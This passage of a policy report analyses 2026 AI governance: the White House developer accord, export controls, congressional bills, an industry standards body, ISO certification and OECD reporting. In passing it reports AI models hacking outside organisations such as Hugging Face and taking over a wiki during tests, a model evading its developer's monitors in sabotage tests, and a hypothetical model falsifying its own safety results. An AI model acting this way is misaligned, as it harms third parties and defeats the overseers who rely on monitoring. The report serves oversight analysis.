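2. internal oversight staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking or otherwise entering systems they should not;
3. evaluation by independent outsiders;
4. an independent committee of the board that reviews progress on the controls.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not, though both had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which Meta had refused to sign. Some developers are therefore selective about which commitments they accept. Meta's choices look like a preference for lighter rules, since the Code is far more detailed than the accord and has a regulator behind it. But signing the accord does not reduce Meta's obligations under the AI Act, and its reasons for these choices may have been partly political.

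The accord addresses alignment directly, unlike the June order. This probably reflects the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations during tests. The commitment to give oversight staff real authority also looked timely, because on the day of the announcement the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models attacked Hugging Face.

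No one announced a means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the developers' "self-policing", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. Trump still opposed federal legislation at the time, so the accord served as a substitute.

### The December deadlines

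Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new task force that oversees the accord. It started work in October and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This gives developers another place to send reports, besides California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office.

The accord originally had no dates, but the task force and the six signatories agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

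| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

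The controls are to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas, so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This wording would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it would be less useful against a model that stayed inside its permitted systems and falsified the results of its own safety tests.

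Three of the five commitments are due within a month of the meeting, which is fast for this field. But a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because the accord sets no date for completing an audit. There is no penalty for missing any deadline.

The accord sets dates but no common criteria for what the auditors should check. Because the minimum standards are internal, two companies could pass audits against quite different standards. Each company also picks its own auditor, so it can favour a lenient one, as some governments did with election monitors. Using a respected auditor that published its methods would reduce this risk. Competition for customers might encourage this, but so far the accord doesn't require it.

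### How the four instruments compare

| | Legal basis | What the public can see | Appeal | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Agreement between CAISI and each company | The agreements require no publication of results | No formal route known | No direct penalty |
| June framework | Executive order, with no statute behind mandatory review | The order, but not the framework | None published; the order creates no enforceable rights | Officially nothing, though export controls remain available |
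| Export-control letter | Probably the Export Control Reform Act | Neither the letter nor its reasons | Mainly within the Commerce Department | Civil or criminal penalties |
| September accord | None | The main commitments and dates | Not applicable | No penalty |

Of the four, only export controls have clear legal force, and they are the hardest to challenge. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from the main statute under which companies sue federal agencies. Anthropic might still have argued in court that the letter went beyond what the act allows, but a lawsuit could easily have lasted longer than the 19 days the company's models were unavailable.

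The order and the letter also conflicted in practice, though not in law. The president's order told developers that review would be voluntary, while a cabinet member's letter stopped a release that had already happened. This resembles forum shopping more than strategic inconsistency. The administration had several powers and picked the one that would most quickly produce the result it wanted, and there is no sign that anyone wrote the order to undermine export law or the reverse.

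The government used export controls, its strongest instrument, against a jailbreak, which is a misuse problem, but relied on a voluntary accord to deal with models that hacked organisations on their own initiative. This was bad for alignment because it gave developers more reason to fear government action if a customer can trick their model than if the model itself behaves badly. Officials may have had little choice, since export law governs who gets access to a technology and offers no obvious way to require better monitoring inside a company.

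### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer would still have to meet California's requirements.

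**The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent verification organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The Act would give outside evaluation a statutory basis, which the accord lacks. But it could also multiply the venues, because each verifier would interpret what "safe" means. If developers could choose their verifiers and the verifiers' standards differed, developers would have a reason to pick a lenient one.

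Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does. An explicit licensing law would at least address Conner's complaint that Congress never authorised the current system. The Act also uses independent verifiers, but because the government would make the final decision, a weak verifier would do less damage as long as officials were willing to reject its findings.

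The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would come closest to putting one body in charge. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government standards before any deployment, including internal use. The tests would therefore cover behaviour that European law may not cover until a model goes on the market. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company could owe damages for an alignment failure even if it had passed every test.

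The draft would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the department would have a stronger version of the power it used in June, without most of the standards and testing meant to guide its use. CAISI would also need far more staff and expertise than a body built around voluntary agreements.

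None of these bills would necessarily stop the government from choosing among these tools. Unless Congress also restricted the use of export controls on AI models, the Commerce Department could run a public evaluation system and still send a developer a private export-control letter when it wanted a different result.

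## The plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for their own standards authority

The September accord commits six American companies to hiring outside auditors, but it doesn't say what the auditors should check or who is qualified to do the work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the six, were already planning a body that could settle both questions. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had originally wanted the federal government to supervise it.

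### From a federal body to a private one

The plan is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the idea spread quickly. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, proposed a similar body for AI in April. In June all three companies published frameworks for federal AI governance, and Google's framework adopted the FINRA structure.

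Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that on 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body on the same model. Hassabis wanted independent technical experts to review models, with industry paying most of the cost. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) adds that the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for cyber and biological threats. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for such a regulator, which would report to the SEC.

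The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, writes that The Information's sources blamed open opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. But Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises the same report as saying that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations may be right. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, mentions reports that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea.

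The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. They were already in talks by 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks three days later.

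SAFA is therefore hard to describe as an escape from regulation, because the three companies had asked for a supervised regulator and the executives who reportedly opposed it run other companies. Morse and Keohane expect a coalition to found its own body when somebody with a veto blocks the change it wants, which is roughly what happened here. But the companies could want a federal regulator without wanting a strict one. Under the FINRA model they would have helped to write their own rules, and Thomas noted in July that enforcement was the least developed part of the proposals.

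### What the authority would do

According to 李, the companies plan for SAFA to:

- support testing by third parties before a developer releases a model;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

The reporting rules could matter most for alignment. California's law and the EU's Code both define incidents largely by the harm they cause, so they may miss cases like the takeover of the German wiki by OpenAI's agents. A voluntary standard could cover any serious case of a model acting against its developer's intentions, whether or not anyone was hurt. Whether SAFA's standard will be that broad is unknown, and the companies planning SAFA would have to file the reports themselves.

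The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does this, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more. The group also had not decided how the two bodies would divide the work or what the rules for membership would be.

SAFA would set the criteria for which models count as "frontier" and need evaluation. The planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or many open-source developers, though SAFA could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The standards would be voluntary, according to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and Stan notes that the companies had not set out any enforcement powers.

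The companies do not appear to have announced SAFA's launch by early December. The accord requires them to engage outside auditors by 31 December, so they will probably choose their first auditors before SAFA can accredit any. If SAFA later adopts demanding qualifications, some of those auditors might not meet them. How it treated an auditor that one of its founders had already hired would be an early sign of how independent it is.

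### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

FINRA's power comes from federal law, which bars most brokers from dealing with the public unless they belong to a registered securities association. In practice that means FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels can no longer do that business.

FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. They settle most cases by negotiating a penalty with the firm. Otherwise they file a complaint and a hearing panel decides. The firm can then appeal within FINRA, next to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA imposed its largest penalty up to that time, fining the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordering it to pay customers about $12.6 million in restitution for failings that included outages and misleading information.

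The SEC can also change FINRA's rules or add new ones. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls this supervision the "public backstop" of the system.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as planned in September |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers who deal with the public | Rules undecided, standards voluntary |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | Not announced |
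| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not set out |

The most serious difference is probably that SAFA could not compel developers. A developer that disliked one of its decisions could leave and would lose little except some of its reputation.

The lack of a supervisor would affect which rules SAFA writes. Thomas thinks a self-regulator under no pressure will do best to write one set of rules that meets its minimum obligations and then stop. A supervisor can prevent this if it can demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the self-regulator's version is inadequate. SAFA would face only the possibility that Congress will act one day.

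Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body's rules cannot legally bind companies unless the government approves them. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas asks whether a FINRA for AI could survive this kind of constitutional challenge, in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). An authority that stays private and voluntary largely avoids the problem because it claims no legal power.

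However, a private body has no protection from antitrust law. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for coordination on safety, and suggests that until then the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement with similar protection. Without either, SAFA's members could probably share testing methods with little legal risk. An agreement to delay their most capable models would do the most to prevent the release of a misaligned model, but its legal risk would be much greater.

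### Expertise, speed and the lack of a public alternative

The companies know more about their models than any regulator does, and a private body can pay for people with similar knowledge. Thomas puts a good AI engineer's pay at about $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Frazier also argues in the paper's abstract that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging the developers' safeguards.

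A private body can also move faster. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion article, presents speed as the main argument for a self-regulator, because frontier AI changes much faster than federal agencies usually write rules. It also mentions an earlier Examiner article that attacked FINRA and similar bodies as opaque and unaccountable. SAFA would be even less accountable than those bodies because it would have no federal supervisor.

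Competition between members could make up for some of this. Thomas argues that companies in a self-regulator want their rivals scrutinised, and that because each rule costs some members more than others, at least one will usually gain from enforcing it. Competition could work reasonably well for enforcing a rule on outside testing, because rivals can see when a company breaks it. The argument is less convincing for a rule that would be expensive for all three founders.

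The companies could fairly claim in September that no government body was about to provide what they were planning, but it is less clear that they needed a new organisation to write the standards. In June the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the US in ISO, had publicised a new effort to write a risk management framework for frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part through a consensus-based committee. OpenAI was also backing a separate body, Appia, which is to turn international standards and other established frameworks into practical criteria for assessing AI, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

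ANSI's process gives outsiders a say, but consensus takes time, and a risk management standard would not by itself get a model tested. Speed is therefore a good reason to set up a testing body. It is a weaker reason to let only three companies define a reportable incident, because writing the definition requires no secret knowledge and the result affects people outside the industry.

Public alternatives have also become more plausible since September. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies, and that Representative Trahan had published the revised FRONTIER Act. Neither the proposals nor the bill is law yet.

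### Self-policing and the exclusion of rivals

*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026), from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues from the history of finance that a self-regulator could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. ARI, an advocacy group, takes a stricter position in *The path for federal frontier AI governance*. It says that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but that those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write them. It wants mandatory standards ultimately set by government, and says developers have gone back on safety commitments over the past year.

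This is a good objection to SAFA replacing regulation but a weaker one to SAFA supplementing it, because developers already write most of their own safety thresholds. A shared threshold would at least make their promises comparable, and would be harder for one company to relax quietly.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian rival Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Both he and the three companies have a commercial interest in their positions.

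Being left out of the first round would at first spare developers such as Cohere and Meta the cost of compliance. But if large customers began to ask for audits by SAFA's accredited auditors, these developers would have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, would be in the hardest position. They cannot monitor or withdraw a model once others are running it, so a standard that required either would rule them out. Such a standard might be justified for a very dangerous model, because releasing it openly does add risk. It would look more like protection from competition if SAFA applied the same requirement to weaker models whose misuse or misbehaviour could do little harm.

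Thomas would have the government supervisor set the membership threshold, which determines whom the rules cover, because established companies would otherwise set it to suit themselves. The supervisor would also write the rules for open-weight models. SAFA's founders plan to have SAFA set the membership threshold itself.

SAFA could not override stricter laws elsewhere, and the existing recognition clauses would do little to help it. California could accept SAFA's reporting rules only if a federal agency adopted them first. A standard from three American companies would also have difficulty qualifying as an international one under the EU's Code.

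The founders are not known to have asked any government to accept SAFA's standards in place of legal duties, though OpenAI made a similar request to California in 2025. The greater risk is that lawmakers treat a working private body as a reason not to act. Early participants would also have an advantage if Congress did act, since Thomas expects the norms they set to survive once the law recognises a self-regulator. That could be good for safety if the early rules are strict, but if they are weak, Congress would start with weak rules that three very large companies would defend.

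### Licensed private regulators that compete

Another proposal would replace the single industry body with several private regulators that a government licenses and oversees. Developers could choose among them or opt out. The regulators would compete on cost, technical standards and how they verify compliance. Certification would protect a developer from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

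The proposal has several safeguards against a race to the bottom, in which developers pick the most lenient regulator:

- the government would license only regulators that are competent and independent of the industry;
- it would review them periodically and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations;
- a developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose its legal protection.

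Revoking a regulator's licence could make developers choose regulators more carefully, provided that the developers it had certified also lost the protection that came with their certificates. A developer would then have a reason to avoid a regulator with a reputation for leniency.

The history of credit rating agencies suggests that licensing alone is not enough. American regulators officially recognised the main agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, but the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed. A similar system for AI would need a government office that could repeat some of the private regulators' tests and identify lenient regulators before a disaster. The office would need much of the expertise that the government turned to private regulators for, although checking a sample of tests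 takes fewer people than running all of them.

The protection from lawsuits is also aimed at misuse by customers. It would help developers less when a model causes harm without being directed to, so the proposal gives companies less incentive to join over alignment risks than over misuse risks.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Several of the same companies helped write a much lighter text in the autumn of 2026. King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, developed ten principles in confidential talks with participants and published them on 4 December.

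Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the organisations whose people contributed to the principles. Sources disagree on whether the companies signed anything. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) cites the BBC and calls several of them signatories. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) says the principles carry no list of signatories, and Ditchley refers only to contributors.

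According to *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), the principles state that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", that people must remain accountable where the stakes are highest, and that caution at the frontier is common sense. Honesty by design is close to the aim of an alignment requirement, but the principle includes no test for honesty and no duty to report a model that deceives people. A developer could endorse all ten principles without changing how it trains or releases a model.

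Ditchley says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, so they do not compete with SAFA or any law. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Hassabis, who had proposed the standards body in July, praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to questions about values.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang reportedly opposed the draft order that would have created a supervised regulator, but the company signed the White House accord and contributed to the Dumfries principles, neither of which has penalties. This fits a company that prefers commitments nobody can enforce. It also fits Huang's stated view that predictions of AI destroying humanity have no scientific basis. Someone who believes that would see little reason for a regulator but might still endorse safety and honesty in general terms.

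## ISO certification and OECD reporting as evidence of safety

Developers can cite two schemes linked to established international institutions as evidence that they manage AI risks responsibly. ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard, and private auditors certify companies against it. The OECD publishes companies' answers to a questionnaire about a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed on in 2023. Both schemes are voluntary, and most of the leading American developers take part in them.

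### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A management-system standard specifies how an organisation should run some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires companies to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, an online guide, explains how a company gets a certificate:

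1. The company decides which products and activities its management system will cover.
2. It goes through the 38 controls in the standard's annex and declares which ones apply.
3. It runs the system long enough to produce records.
4. An auditor examines a sample of that evidence.
5. The auditor's firm, known as a certification body, issues the certificate.

Certification bodies, not ISO, audit developers, and national accreditation services check those bodies. In January 2026 Britain's service accredited its first certification body for this standard, the British Standards Institution. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* describes a companion standard that sets requirements for the auditors' competence and consistency. The White House accord of September 2026 has no equivalent, so a developer has less freedom to pick a poor auditor under the ISO scheme than under the accord.

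CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The certificates vary in scope. Google's covers its cloud platform, Workspace office software and the Gemini app, according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* reports that OpenAI claims coverage for its consumer and business products and models. Anthropic publishes its certificate on a website for customers.

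BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* reports that companies' certifications usually cover the services that matter most to their customers, and that only some cover internal use of AI. This is a serious gap for alignment. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which a certificate limited to products on sale might not cover.

### How a certified company's model can still evade oversight

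OpenAI illustrates the difference between certifying a company and testing its models. It reports that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors in sabotage tests. The tests measured what the model could do when asked, so they do not show that it tends to deceive people, but they do show that OpenAI's monitors would not reliably catch a model that did.

OpenAI can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate despite this result. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may evade its monitors, and Google Cloud acknowledges that it does not mandate specific AI controls. An auditor who examined this risk would check whether OpenAI had identified it, assigned responsibility for it, decided what to do under its own criteria and kept a record. If it had, OpenAI could release the model and still pass the audit.

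A company could also fail its audit because it kept no records, even if its model had never deceived a tester. The certificate is still some evidence of safety, since a company that loses track of its failed tests is unlikely to fix the causes. CEPA warns that certification does not guarantee accurate answers or prevent misuse, but it also calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark". Customers who see such a mark may well assume that somebody has tested the model.

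### Who takes part in ISO's AI committee, and how fast it works

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee that wrote the standard, has a broad membership, in which Fort includes Germany, Egypt, Brazil, Canada and India. The national bodies cast the votes, but they rely on experts whose employers usually pay for their time and travel. Cihon and colleagues point out that simultaneous AI meetings around the world burden civil society groups, while powerful organisations can more easily send someone to every forum. Companies and consultancies supplied most participants in JTC 21, the committee's European counterpart, and SC 42 may well be similar.

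Fort rates a globally inclusive group like SC 42 high for legitimacy but low for expertise and responsiveness. Part of the problem is that ISO and IEC start work on a subject only when their members propose and approve it, so a standard on deception needs a national body to ask for one. Beyond its general series on AI testing, SC 42 does not appear to have begun work on evaluating frontier models for deception or loss of control. The joint tests that governments' AI safety institutes run are closer to that subject.

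An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, while OpenAI's models went from "high" to "Critical" on the company's cybersecurity scale between February and September 2026. On the usual five-year cycle, a revision of ISO/IEC 42001 would come at the end of 2028, although Fort notes that the committee can start one at any time.

Slow standard-setting does less harm to a management standard than to a test. An instruction to make someone responsible for a risk will still make sense in five years, but a detailed test for deception could be useless by then because developers may have trained their models on it or the models may have learned to recognise it.

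### The OECD's questionnaire

In October 2023, the G7 leaders agreed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which offers only "voluntary guidance". It lists 11 actions for developers, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

In 2024 the G7 governments wanted a way to monitor whether companies were following the Code, so the OECD developed a reporting framework. Leading AI companies, academics and civil society groups contributed, and 20 organisations in 10 countries tested it, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD launched it in February 2025.

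Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study published by the Brookings Institution, describe the first version. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) It had 39 questions in seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and securing information;
- transparency about advanced systems;
- governance and incident management;
- labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin;
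- research on safety and on reducing harm to society;
- benefits for people and the world.

An organisation can submit a report only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. This excludes developers based in China, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The table combines the certificate holders with the OECD's list of published reports as it stood on 30 November 2026.

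| Developer | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | OECD report in 2025 | OECD report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes, for named products | Yes | Apparently |
| Microsoft | Yes, for parts of its AI operations | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes, for parts of AWS | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Not among the holders CEPA names | No | No |
| Meta | Not among the holders CEPA names | No | No |
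| xAI | Not among the holders CEPA names | No | No |

By May 2026, more than 50 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral, had promised to report under a revised version of the OECD's reporting framework (OECD, 2026). The OECD has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027, so they still have time to be included. Anthropic was not on the list of pledges but reported anyway.

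Meta and xAI have not reported to the OECD. The burden of reporting is unlikely to be the main reason, since a preparatory school in South Korea has reported twice. Both companies signed the White House accord, so they do not refuse every safety commitment. They may see little to gain from an OECD report.

### Whether anyone checks the answers

Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess whether its answers are true. The organisation itself attests to their accuracy.

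The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for giving inaccurate information or acting contrary to its report. Its staff do not look for such cases, so a journalist, researcher or whistleblower would probably have to find one. The OECD can also remove organisations that go more than a year without reporting. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025, so by the end of November 2026 the company was at risk of removal.

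The OECD states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code, and that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. A developer that presented its report to a regulator as proof of compliance would therefore contradict the OECD, which published the report.

### What analyses of the reports found

Bogen and colleagues reviewed the 24 reports that the OECD had received by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on particular models and ten did both.

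Most answers were general and hard to verify. Organisations described their safety evaluations and their red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most also did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions were about whether an organisation did something, not how it did it.

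Some developers of the most capable models gave less detail than smaller companies, even though they had more staff to write the answers. They linked to their own system cards and safety policies instead. Linking can avoid repetition, but a company can change a linked page later, which makes it harder to tell what it originally reported.

The OECD's own assessment, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, was more favourable. It found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that several participants had improved coordination between their technical, legal and executive teams while preparing their reports. These findings are compatible with the criticisms, since filling in the questionnaire may make a company better organised without giving outsiders much evidence about its models.

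### Efforts to strengthen the Code in 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in May 2026. It has different questions for model developers, application developers and companies that use AI, and it covers AI agents. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that some questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so analysts can count how many organisations report a practice. The Code's 11 actions stayed the same.

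The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data that an agent can reach. Such an assessment would be especially relevant to incidents like the Hugging Face attack, in which the danger came partly from what the models could access. But most of the 31 are not frontier developers, so these first counts provide little evidence about the companies whose models pose the greatest risks.

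Others wanted to go beyond the questionnaire. At the G7 summit in June, AI executives proposed sharing some oversight with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. In October, the chair of a G7 digital ministers' meeting issued a statement on frontier AI safety that included a high-level expert group as an option, according to a Japanese news site (春夏冬, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, 2026).

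The most detailed commitments came in November, in a declaration that France promoted as the Paris Call. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) builds on the Hiroshima process and other initiatives. Signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to misalignment and loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and accept independent third-party evaluation. These commitments address two of the main weaknesses that Bogen and colleagues found in the OECD reports.

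OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call on 9 November, but Google, Meta and xAI were not among the initial signatories. Canada and France were the only G7 countries to sign, so the declaration cannot be treated as a revision of the G7's Code. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

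The signatories also commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". The word "recognized" could come to cover a wide range of standards. One government might recognise a demanding test for deception while another accepts an ISO management certificate.

### Why companies use these venues

Companies probably get ISO certificates mainly for their customers. CEPA describes certification as reassurance for nervous corporate buyers, and a company that sells worldwide can show the same certificate everywhere. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards had given the company structure for managing AI risks and data security.

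Companies report to the OECD for more varied reasons. The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, based partly on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, found that their motives depended on whom they wanted to reach. Those addressing international bodies, for example, wanted visibility and a way to show that they followed international norms. Others wanted to prepare for regulation or reassure clients.

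Both venues are also undemanding. A company chooses the scope of its certificate and the amount of detail in its OECD report, and it cannot fail either one because of a model's test results. Participants in the OECD scheme strongly oppose ranking the reports because they think it would punish honesty. That concern is reasonable because a company that disclosed its failures could rank below one that hid them. But Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may also resist comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices. Without comparison, a company with excellent safety practices gets little more credit than a mediocre one.

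So far, ISO certification and OECD reporting have supplemented the law. No frontier developer is known to have asked a government to accept an ISO certificate or an OECD report in place of a legal duty. OpenAI's request to California relied on other frameworks.

That could change if governments began to recognise certificates. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* argues that countries should recognise each other's certification of AI systems that meet strong safety standards from inclusive bodies such as ISO. This would save companies from repeating the same tests in every country. But ISO/IEC 42001 would be a poor basis for mutual recognition, because auditors certify a company's management system, not its AI systems.

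### Company participation in the OECD and the UN

Cihon and colleagues observed in 2020 that leading AI firms had joined the OECD's expert group but did not seem to give UN forums similar priority. They thought it plausible that firms gained influence by choosing which forums to take part in.

The first part of the observation still holds. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) acknowledges that leading developers helped the OECD write its questionnaire, and five of the eight developers in the table have since submitted at least one report. Their chief executives also sat beside heads of government at the 2026 G7 summit.

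It is less clear whether companies still neglect the UN, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* concludes that this forum is advancing and that corporate leaders now take part in international AI governance generally. But the OECD describes its framework as the only international one through which organisations report on trustworthy AI, so companies had no equivalent UN scheme to join. The G7 governments chose the OECD for this job and asked companies to report there. The companies' reports to the OECD are therefore weak evidence that they prefer it to the UN.

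### The case for voluntary procedures as a first step

Supporters think later laws could draw on shared procedures and public reports. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* argued in 2025 that no other transparency initiative had OECD reporting's structure and its support from states and companies, including the leading American developers. Bogen and colleagues add that public reports can help organisations converge on common terms, definitions and evaluations. A regulator would need all of these to write a rule that companies could follow.

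AI companies already published safety frameworks before California passed SB 53, so legislators could require them without inventing a new procedure or proving that it was feasible. OECD reports could help legislators in the same way by showing that most developers already follow a particular practice.

In Europe, JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, and CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026. But CEPA notes that the two standards overlap, so a company with an ISO system has already done some of the work for the European one. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both, at a cost that large developers can absorb more easily than small ones.

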